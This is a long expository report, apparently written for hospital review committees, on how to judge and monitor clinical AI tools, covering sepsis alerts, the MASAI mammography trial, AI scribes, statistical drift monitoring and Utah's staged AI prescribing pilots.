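Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The figure is second-hand, and a nurse may reasonably dismiss an alert about a patient already on antibiotics. But if staff responded to a random 13% of alerts from a model with 60% sensitivity, they would respond in only about 8% of sepsis cases. In that case, persuading staff that the alerts were worth reading would matter more than improving the model further.

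#### The response does not work

Patients may not benefit even when staff respond promptly to a tool's alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Cho and colleagues of a tool that predicted which patients might fall. Nurses took more preventive measures and falls dropped at first, but the decline did not last and fall-related injuries did not decrease. A committee should ask what staff will do when a tool flags a patient, and what evidence there is that doing it earlier helps.

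### Before-and-after studies

Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's sepsis model. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after an alert went live and reported 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis afterward. However, they identified patients from billing codes, and an alert can make staff look harder for sepsis and record milder cases, which could lower the odds of death even if care did not improve.

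Recording more mild cases can by itself lower a death rate. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. After the alert goes live, staff also record 50 milder cases that they would previously have missed. Two of these patients die, as they would have without the alert. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15% (22 of 150), although the same number of people have died.

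A comparison group helps separate a tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, in a group of 3,442 physicians. Users' time on each note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, but non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7. In a before-and-after study of users alone, the scribe would have appeared to save half a minute per note, but users' time fell only about 0.2 minutes more than non-users' time.

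The comparison also has to be fair. Researchers at five hospitals studied TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins, and found that deaths were 18.7% lower in relative terms when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* explains why the alert may not have caused the difference. Clinicians may respond faster when the infection is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival. The association between prompt confirmation and survival is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

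### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes most of these problems, but randomised trials of sepsis alerts have given mixed results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* includes randomised studies by Shimabukuro and colleagues, who found shorter stays and fewer deaths with a sepsis tool, and by Scott and colleagues, who found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes they measured.

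Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. Because the analysis combines many systems, a committee can't tell from it whether a particular product works. Kshatri sensibly argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it speeds up treatment without too many alarms or too much unnecessary treatment.

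#### A trial of AI in breast screening

The strongest trial evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography with main results published in 2025 and 2026. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the interim results for the first 80,033 participants, when detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A committee with only the interim report could have concluded that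 AI was no worse than usual reading, but not that it was better.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 12% fewer of these with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can safely replace much of the second reading, but weaker evidence that it prevents advanced disease.

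MASAI is also a trial of one product in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled accuracy studies of AI screening software and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but a new programme's result would probably fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.96. A hospital that wants to rely on MASAI should still test the software on its own images.

### What generative tools add

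Trials of generative tools have mostly measured their effect on clinicians. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* describes a randomised trial of two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla, which improved clinicians' scores on a wellbeing questionnaire by 2.8 and 2.7 points respectively. DAX also reduced clinicians' reported task load, but the review mentions no such benefit for Nabla. Clinicians inevitably knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers.

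AI scribes appear to save clinicians a modest amount of time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent about 13 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled visits than the others did. A hospital may decide that the time savings and happier doctors are worth the price, but neither finding shows that the notes are accurate.

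Accuracy is harder to measure for notes than for alerts because two doctors could write different notes about the same visit and both could be good. A scribe can leave out a detail, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent something. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, since nothing on the page looks wrong. A committee therefore needs people to compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the visits, where patients have agreed to this, and to grade each error by the harm it could do.

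Ko (2026) recommends different controls for predictive and generative models. Controls for predictive models include calibration, alert thresholds and the number of alerts. Those for generative models include tracing each statement to its source, having a person verify the output and limiting what the tool can write into the record.

Human review of AI output is reliable only if people check it carefully. Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, note that a "human in the loop" may be anyone from a pharmacist who assesses the case independently to someone who clicks an alert away. They warn that busy clinicians may accept advice that looks precise without checking it. They do not measure how often this happens, but even a moderate decline in checking could let many more errors through. Suppose one AI-drafted note in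 20 contains a serious error. If doctors catch 90% of these errors, one final note in 200 is wrong. If the software stays the same but doctors become used to good drafts and catch only 50%, one in 40 is wrong, which is five times as many.

Counting corrections will not show whether senior doctors are reading AI drafts closely. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, used the number of revisions after a senior doctor's check as one measure of an AI tool that helped to write discharge letters. This measure is practical, but the number can fall either because the drafts have improved or because the senior doctors have stopped reading closely. To test how closely reviewers read, a hospital could run a pilot that puts known errors into some practice drafts, which never enter a patient's record, and counts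 how many the reviewers find.

### Comparison with drug and research review

An AI committee should compare a sepsis alert with the hospital's current practice, just as a formulary committee compares a new drug with those in stock. Current practice may be an older alert, screening by nurses, or doctors' unaided judgement. The test at four health systems compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis alert on the same patients. It is good evidence for replacing the first version with the second, but it doesn't show that a hospital with no alert should buy one.

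The IRB's test, which weighs risks against expected benefits and knowledge, suits a pilot because it does not require proof that the intervention works. A committee could approve a three-month pilot of a sepsis alert on two wards because the risk is small and the hospital will learn from it, even though the evidence would not justify using the alert throughout the hospital. Routine use should have to meet the formulary committee's comparative standard. A pilot that counts as research may also need IRB approval.

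### Evidence thresholds that rise with risk

A committee cannot demand a randomised trial of every tool, and trying to would delay useful ones. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues propose that AI advice on medicines should get more human review when the possible harm is more severe, harder to reverse or harder to monitor. Nobody has tested their framework in practice, but the same reasoning applies to the evidence a committee requires before approval.

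The harm from a tool depends on how often it makes errors, how many of them staff miss, and how badly a missed error can hurt someone. Good studies reduce uncertainty about the first two, so they are most valuable when a missed error could cause severe harm or when nobody is likely to notice an error in time. The table gives an example with three tiers.

| Tier | Example | Evidence required before routine use |
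|---|---|---|
| Lower: little harm, and staff soon notice errors | A forecast of bed demand that managers compare with the daily count | The vendor's report and a test on the hospital's recent data |
| Middle: serious harm is possible, but usual care or a reviewer should catch many errors | A sepsis alert added to usual care, or a scribe whose drafts the doctor signs | External validation, a silent trial, and a live pilot with a comparison group |
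| Upper: serious harm, and errors are hard to catch or reverse | An agent that orders medicines, or software that replaces one of two mammogram readers | The same evidence, plus a randomised trial in similar patients that shows benefit or rules out meaningful added harm |

A silent trial of a scribe would compare drafts that nobody files with the notes doctors write themselves. A tool in the upper tier without a suitable trial should be available only within approved research. MASAI could count as a suitable trial for the product and kind of screening programme it tested. There is much less evidence for agents that order medicines. MIRA, one such agent, has worked only on simulated cases in a test version of a record system, where its least accurate prescription field was the drug's route of administration.

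A vendor may argue that its product belongs in a lower tier because a clinician makes the final decision. The committee should accept this argument only if clinicians have the time and information to disagree with the product and a pilot shows that they catch its errors.

The committee also needs to set pass marks for each tool. For a sepsis alert, it might require that:

- the alert catches at least half of all sepsis cases, including those for which it gives no usable score;
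- staff examine no more than ten patients per case;
- the median warning before clinicians act is at least one hour.

At the settings used in the four-system study, Epic's second version would pass at Oregon and Emory. It would fail the first requirement at Michigan and MetroHealth, where it would catch 42% and 48% of all cases. Those two hospitals could lower the alert score, but they would get more false alarms. These pass marks are judgements, and no study shows which would be best.

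### Are trials too slow for changing software?

By the time a trial's results are published, the vendor may have replaced the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of its product. Researchers in Norway have since compared that version with version 2.1 in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers the figure hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%.

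This comparison suggests that a software update needs a new trial only if it changes what clinicians do or produces results clearly different from the old version's. A trial tests a way of working, such as giving a second radiologist only the examinations with the highest scores. When the software changes but the way of working stays the same, the hospital can run both versions on the same stored images or live data and look for new kinds of error. Saini and colleagues likewise recommend sending each major update back to the appropriate earlier stage.

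Hospitals also keep software for longer than the objection implies. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model seven years after its release, which was long enough for a trial. The silent trial at Tufts used only 11 weeks of data. *AI as an intervention* acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive. Hospitals should therefore share the cost and reserve these trials for upper-tier tools and widely used middle-tier tools.

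### Can small hospitals validate locally?

Small hospitals see too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, or about 51 each. If a model caught 60% of 51 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 47% to 73%. A hospital that size would need about four times as many cases, or nearly two years of data, to halve that range.

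False alarms are much easier to measure because most patients do not have sepsis. The same two hospitals had more than 11,000 encounters without it, so each could have reliably estimated its alert rate within a few weeks. A small hospital can also check that the model receives the right data, such as blood counts and vital signs, and that the results arrive on time. Its clinicians can read the record of every missed case, which would be impractical at a large hospital.

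Small hospitals can pool their cases to estimate sensitivity more precisely. Eight hospitals of this size would have about 400 cases in the same period, which would narrow the margin of error to around five percentage points either way. They should check for large differences between their individual results before relying on the combined figure. They should not simply borrow the results of a large teaching hospital, because the model in the study by Wong and colleagues performed differently at specialist centres and at sites that included community hospitals. A hospital that cannot pool its cases can still use lower-tier tools, but it should wait for evidence from similar hospitals before adopting a sepsis alert.

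## Statistical methods for monitoring a deployed model

Drift can make a tool worse after it passes local validation, and a hospital cannot assume that the manufacturer will notice. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They describe most current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and want hospitals to replace it with statistical tests with known error rates.

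### From a log entry to a decision

In outline, the work has five steps:

1. Record the software version, inputs, output and time of every run, and what the clinician did next.
2. Find out what happened to the patients, including those the tool did not flag.
3. Compare the tool's performance with a limit that the committee set before launch.
4. If performance crosses the limit, look for the cause.
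5. Repair, restrict or switch off the tool, and check that the remedy worked.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records at several Canadian hospitals. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models analysed angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries, in June and July 2026. Of 607 runs, 92 failed, all because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed. The system shows the reason for each failure. Without that explanation, a clinician could mistake a missing result for a normal one.

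Finding the true outcomes is usually the hardest step, because they can arrive late, cost a lot to establish or never become available. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the sepsis alert did not flag 830, of whom 20 had sepsis. A doctor who read 100 of those charts at random would find only two or three missed cases. Most hospitals will therefore need a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to every record, and a doctor to check a sample by hand.

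Clinicians' ratings are a poor substitute for outcomes. In Montreal, 78% of 638 ratings were positive, but only 14.9% of the reports were rated. Depending on what clinicians thought of the rest, the share of all reports they viewed positively could be from 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians look more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the ratings do not give an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

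The limit should reflect a drop that would matter to patients. A committee that approved a sepsis alert at 80% sensitivity might decide in advance to act if it falls to 70%, because it is easy to find reasons to tolerate a decline once it has appeared. In the Canadian system, a model that breaches the limits on fairness or calibration goes back to a silent trial, and staff restore an earlier version if the problem persists. This works only if someone has the authority to stop the tool.

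### Inputs, calibration and the link to the outcome

The right repair depends on what has changed. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review the main causes of decline, which for a sepsis alert could look like this:

| What changed | Example | What staff can check | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The laboratory starts to report a blood test in different units | Missing values, averages and the number of alerts | Repair the data feed, or validate the tool on the new kind of patient |
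| Calibration | Sepsis becomes more common, and predicted risks are now too low | Observed cases against the number predicted | Recalibrate the scores |
| Link between inputs and outcome | New guidelines change which patients count as having sepsis | Sensitivity and predictive value | Retrain or replace the model |

These changes can overlap. A new link between inputs and outcome will often spoil calibration too, for example.

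Staff can check inputs every day without waiting for outcomes, so these checks are the quickest way to notice that a laboratory feed has stopped. But they miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes when the inputs look the same. They can also flag changes too small to matter. If a hospital sees 100,000 patients a year and their average age rises from 60.0 to 60.3, a standard test would find the difference statistically significant, although it would hardly affect the model.

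Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, then for a drop in performance, and then identifying the patients it affects. With that order, a hospital doesn't have to establish outcomes when the data haven't changed. It should still check outcomes on a fixed schedule, since performance sometimes declines without a visible change in the inputs.

Hospitals need to check calibration separately from how well a model ranks patients. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed this drift. The basic check is to add up the predicted risks and compare the total with the number of cases. If the risks for 500 patients add up to 50 cases and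 75 occur, the predicted risks are too low, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

### Control charts and repeated tests

Any measure of performance varies from month to month. A control chart helps staff distinguish this ordinary variation from a real decline. The chart plots a statistic over time against a control limit and triggers an alarm when the statistic first crosses it (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*).

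Suppose a hospital has 40 sepsis patients a month and its alert normally catches 80% of them, or 32. The limit is commonly set three standard errors below the average, which here is 61%, so the alarm would go off in any month when the alert caught 24 patients or fewer. A false alarm would occur about once in 340 months. But if the alert's true sensitivity fell to 70%, the hospital would wait about nine months on average to find out.

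A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it carries evidence forward from one patient to the next. In a simple version, staff add three points for each sepsis case the alert misses and subtract one for each it catches, but never let the total fall below zero. At 80% sensitivity, 100 cases add 60 points and subtract 80, so the total tends to stay low. At 70%, they add 90 and subtract 70, so it climbs. With an alarm at 20 points, the hospital would detect the fall to 70% after about 70 cases on average, or less than two months. It would also get a false alarm about every 555 cases, or roughly once every 14 months. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if an investigation takes a few days.

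A hypothesis test applies a similar check to one batch of patients. It assumes that performance has not fallen by more than the agreed amount, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be unlikely under it. When there are few cases, the absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that performance has held up. If an alert catches 14 of 20 patients with sepsis, its observed sensitivity is 70%. But an alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch 14 or fewer about 20% of the time, so a test at the usual 5% level would not flag the result.

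Repeating the test creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time if the model's performance is exactly at the level the test assumes. A hospital that runs a separate test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If it tests five groups of patients separately each month, it runs 60 tests a year, and the chance rises to about 95%, assuming the results are independent.

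Staff who receive many false alarms may stop investigating them, much as nurses may stop reading sepsis alerts. One remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. A level of about 0.4% for each monthly test keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%, but each test then needs nearly twice as many cases to detect the same decline. A CUSUM chart needs no separate correction because staff set its alarm limit to account for repeated checking.

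### How many cases a test needs

The required sample depends on the size of the decline, the false alarm rate and the power, which is the chance of detecting the decline if it is real. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 109 patients must all have the condition, because only those patients count towards sensitivity. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital needs about 2,180 patients to find 109 with the condition. The table shows how long this would take at a hospital with 10,000 suitable patients a year.

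| What the hospital wants to test | Patients needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A condition with 5% prevalence | 2,180 | 11 weeks |
| The same condition in a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients | 21,800 | 2.2 years |
| A condition with 1% prevalence | 10,900 | 13 months |
| A condition with 0.1% prevalence | 109,000 | 11 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the original 80% is exact. If the hospital estimated the 80% from a silent trial, it would need about 231 cases in that trial and another 231 afterwards.

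A hospital-wide test is also unlikely to reveal a decline in a small subgroup. Suppose sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% in a group that contributes a tenth of the cases and stays the same in everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls only to 77%, a change few monitoring plans would catch. Feng and colleagues compare three standards a hospital could monitor: average predictive values, predictive values in chosen subgroups, and a requirement that predictions not be overconfident for any type of patient. The stricter standards can reveal a problem sooner, but they are harder to interpret. An alarm under the strictest standard may mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start. Testing several subgroups also brings back the problem of repeated tests.

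For rare conditions and small groups, a hospital can pool results with other hospitals that use the same version of the model. It can also test for a larger fall, since a drop from 80% to 60% takes only about 29 cases to detect. Smaller declines may then go unnoticed, and the committee should record that it accepts this. Reading the chart of every missed case is worthwhile however few cases there are, because two similar misses may reveal a fault long before a statistical test could confirm it. Staff incident reports help for the same reason.

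### When treatment hides accuracy

Monitoring becomes misleading when a tool changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its true positive predictive value is 40%. If staff respond by treating all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations, the apparent positive predictive value falls to 20%, even though the alert is no less accurate.

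Treatment also lowers the alert's measured sensitivity. If the alert missed another ten patients who went on to deteriorate, it identified 40 of the 50 who would have deteriorated without treatment, or 80%. After treatment, the records show 30 deteriorations, of which the alert had flagged 20, or 67%. Treating unflagged patients can distort the figures in the other direction. If a nurse spots a patient whom the alert missed and treats him in time, the records will show an unflagged patient who never deteriorated, and the alert will appear to have been right.

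A control chart built on these figures can mislead. When staff get better at treating flagged patients, the apparent predictive value falls and may set off an alarm. The value rises back towards 40% if tired staff begin to ignore the alert, and the chart then shows an improvement although care has worsened. Retraining on the same records would make the problem worse, since the model could learn to classify patients like those whom staff saved as low risk.

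The problem is worst for predictions of future events, such as deterioration or readmission. It matters less for tools that detect something already present, such as a tumour on a scan, because treatment does not change what was there at the time of the reading.

Statistical adjustment takes fewer resources than the other remedies. Analysts compare flagged patients who received the extra treatment with similar patients who did not, and use the difference to estimate what would have happened without it. This requires some untreated patients of every kind and good records of why staff treated some patients and not others. Suppose staff in the example had left 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated. If those 20 were typical, about eight would deteriorate, which gives the correct predictive value of 40%. But if staff withheld treatment because those patients looked well, perhaps only two would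 deteriorate, and a comparison that ignored this reason would put the predictive value at 10%.

Random assignment avoids that guesswork. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission, where a hospital could randomly choose which patients get an early follow-up appointment. A hospital could not ethically withhold antibiotics at random from patients who seem to have sepsis, but it might hide a small random share of alerts with borderline scores and leave doctors free to treat as they see fit. It would need to consult its IRB, and the results would accumulate slowly. If it hid 100 alerts a year, an observed predictive value of 40% after the first year would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and would apply only to borderline scores.

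A third option is to judge the tool by evidence that treatment is less likely to affect, such as a blood test taken before treatment began. But staff may order more tests for flagged patients, and so find more disease among them. Small hospitals will probably have to rely on adjustment and such early evidence. They should at least plot the share of alerts that staff act on beside the predictive value, so that nobody mistakes a change in care for a change in the model.

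### Monitoring an agent that writes in the record

Most of these methods assume a score and an outcome, but an agent that edits a patient's chart produces neither. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor Canvas Medical, which employs the lead author, monitored such an agent. The agent, Hyperscribe, turns the conversation during a visit into structured changes to the record, such as a new diagnosis or a draft prescription.

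#### Comments from clinicians

Clinicians who used the agent left 107 comments between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, in 42 of them, was that it failed to produce the right entries, often because it wrote too brief a treatment plan. Eight comments were about statements it had attributed to the wrong person. In one case, it recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's. Such complaints became rare after the vendor rewrote the agent's instructions and changed its speech recognition supplier.

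Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. The product may have improved, but the comments came from early adopters who chose to write them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that analysts cannot judge relative performance from incident counts unless they know how much people used the system. A hospital should therefore count errors per 100 visits in a random sample.

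Counting comments by theme can also hide the most serious one. Shah and colleagues describe data from one patient contaminating another's record, with no clear cause, as an example of a fault that needed extended research. A hospital should investigate even a single report of that kind immediately, whatever the averages are.

#### Technical checks

The agent logs each stage of its work, from the recording to the final entry, so engineers can trace where an error began. During testing, 6.6% of attempts to write a note ran into at least one technical error. Automatic retries fixed most of these, and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded. This success rate counts every completed note, even one that wrongly recorded a father's illness as the patient's.

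#### Controlled changes

Before release, each new version had to write notes for the same 823 cases, most of them from real visits. Twenty clinicians had written criteria for a good note in each case, and software scored the notes. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions, though a quarter of the notes from the later versions still scored about 80% or less.

Nearly all of the improvement came when the vendor moved to newer versions of the underlying language models. The first four versions of the scribe included several of the vendor's own changes to instructions and structure, but their median scores all stayed between 83% and 84%. With the newer language models, the score rose to 95%. This is good evidence that an update from a vendor's supplier can matter more than the vendor's own changes, so a hospital needs to know which language model its scribe uses and when that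 model changes.

The clinicians spent 919 hours setting up the method, after which each new version cost about $3,600 to test. A hospital could start with 50 of its own cases, which would take about 30 hours in all if two clinicians each spent 18 minutes, the median in the study, on every case. The hospital should withhold some of the cases from the vendor, because engineers who see every test case can tune the product to them.

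Staff should also run the same version of a model twice on the same cases to learn how much its answers vary without an update. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology examination when researchers repeated the questions months later. Some of that change may have been drift, but language models can also answer the same question differently on the same day.

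### What staged review can establish

Another way to control an agent is to review all of its work at first and less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. The AI can choose only from a list of skin treatments, and it must refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne to a physician. The stages below follow ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column shows the highest error rate still plausible if reviewers found no errors.

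| Stage | Physician review | Plausible error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Up to 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Up to 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Depends on the number reviewed |

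The calculation asks how high the true error rate, p, could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors in n cases:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p is roughly 3 ÷ n, which gives 3.0% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. A first stage with no serious mistakes would therefore rule out an AI that makes them in one case out of ten, but not one that makes them in one case out of 50. That may be acceptable for a skin cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

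To advance in the pilot, the AI needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. An AI whose true rate of agreement was 93% would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because physicians who see the AI's choice first may go along with it, and because the rate counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally.

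The state also has a more direct safety test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI must not miss a single "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have blocked or referred. Only patients who need a hard stop can show whether the AI passes this test. If ten of the first 100 patients needed one and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of such patients. A hospital could learn more by adding invented patients who should trigger each hard-stop rule, as long as nobody sends their prescriptions to a pharmacy.

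Reviewing a sample catches far fewer errors than reviewing every prescription. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month with errors in 1% of them, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one error. Most of the ten errors would go unnoticed unless a patient complained or had a side effect. Published accounts differ on how often physicians will review cases. The state and the company describe weekly reviews followed by monthly samples, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples.

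Two earlier Utah pilots cover only repeat prescriptions. In one of them, Legion Health must exceed 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If its true agreement were 97%, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage. If it were 98%, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing the second. The larger stage is a far better test, so hospitals should be slow to relax their checks after a small test.

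In the other pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs. The state originally let it move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 in each group of drugs. This change was sensible because no errors in 250 cases would suggest an overall error rate below about 1.2%, but with only 25 cases in each of ten groups, the rate in any one group could be as high as 11%.

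Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to stop the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was still checking every prescription renewal. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it was too early for firm conclusions.

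The most useful feature of the Nolla pilot for hospitals to copy is that a severe adverse event returns the AI to full physician review. The event must also be reported to the state within 24 hours. A hospital that lets an agent draft medication orders could adopt the same rule and review larger samples of orders for drugs that can do more harm.

### Vendor updates

All this evidence applies to a particular version of the software. Guan and colleagues explain that an update can improve a model at one task and make it worse at another, or make it lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients. Average performance can stay the same despite these changes. Suppose the old and new versions of a sepsis alert each catch 160 of the same 200 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 80%, but the new one catches 15 whom the old one missed and misses 15 whom the old one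 caught. Someone should still read the charts of the 15 newly missed patients, in case they have something in common.

If a company has filed a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, hospitals should ask for the details, because they show what may change and how the company will test it. But the plan does not establish that an update works on a given hospital's patients. It also offers no help with note-writing tools that the FDA does not regulate, so hospitals need to secure their own rights by contract. A good contract would require the vendor to:

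- give written notice, such as 60 days, of any change to the model, its inputs, its default settings or an underlying language model;
- supply test results for the old and new versions on the same cases;
- let the hospital run the new version silently beside the old one;
- let the hospital delay the update or return to the previous version.

Even 60 days may be too short to gather enough new cases. A hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year sees about 82 in that time, fewer than the 109 needed for the test described above. So it should keep a set of past cases with confirmed outcomes, and regularly add recent ones to keep the set current.

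The committee does not need to review every update in full. As with changes to an approved study, staff can settle small ones and refer the rest:

| Change | Review |
|---|---|
| New colours or wording on the screen that do not alter the output or hide a warning | Staff record the version |
| A retrained model, a new alert threshold or a new underlying language model | Staff run the stored cases and a silent comparison, and one experienced member approves the result |
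| A new group of patients, a new use or new power to act, such as placing orders | The full committee treats it as a new application |
| Any update that fails the agreed limits or produces a new kind of serious error | The hospital keeps the old version until the full committee decides |

Urgent security repairs are an exception, because waiting could leave patients' records exposed. The hospital can install them at once, run the stored cases the same day, and watch the number of alerts and missing inputs closely for the following week.

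## Incident reports, recalls and periodic reviews after approval

Statistical monitoring measures only what a hospital has decided in advance to count. Committees learn of other problems from staff incident reports, manufacturers' recalls and scheduled reviews of products already in use. Formulary committees and IRBs have worked with such information for decades and have often found it late, incomplete or impossible to interpret.

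### Drug reviews and reaction reports

A medication-use evaluation compares how staff use a drug with the committee's criteria. For the anticoagulant, a pharmacist might take the records of 100 patients who received it and count how many had an approved reason for treatment, how many got the right dose for their kidney function and how many bled. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend these evaluations for drugs that are new, expensive, heavily used or prone to problems. Because the pharmacist starts with patients who took the drug, the result is a rate. If 12 of the 100 received too high a dose, the committee can change the order screen and repeat the count later to see whether the figure has fallen.

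A class review compares all the stocked drugs that serve the same purpose. Because these reviews are scheduled, the committee can catch gradual changes that no single event would prompt it to examine, such as a new trial that favours one drug or a shift in prices.

A side effect is reported only if someone suspects that a drug caused it. A doctor, nurse or patient with that suspicion can tell the hospital, the manufacturer or the FDA. Ciccarello and colleagues advise formulary committees to review their own hospital's reports, including near misses, along with events at other organisations. The FDA said in March 2026 that it had been processing about six million reports a year on drugs, devices and other products in seven databases, which it was merging into one.

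Most adverse drug reactions never reach such a database. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so nobody can reliably calculate the true number of reactions by scaling up the reports. Ten reports would mean about 56 reactions if 82% went unreported, and 500 if 98% did.

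Reports can still reveal a new danger quickly if the harm is unusual. RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of babies whose bowel had folded in on itself, a rare and dangerous condition. Federal health officials advised doctors to stop giving the vaccine. Reports did much less to reveal that the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) caused heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among older people who take painkillers, so no single case stood out, and it took randomised trials to establish the risk.

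Errors by AI tools differ in the same way. If an AI scribe records an amputation the patient never had, any reader can see that something is wrong. But staff may not notice if a sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, because doctors and alerts miss some cases of sepsis anyway.

### Continuing review and the flood of event reports

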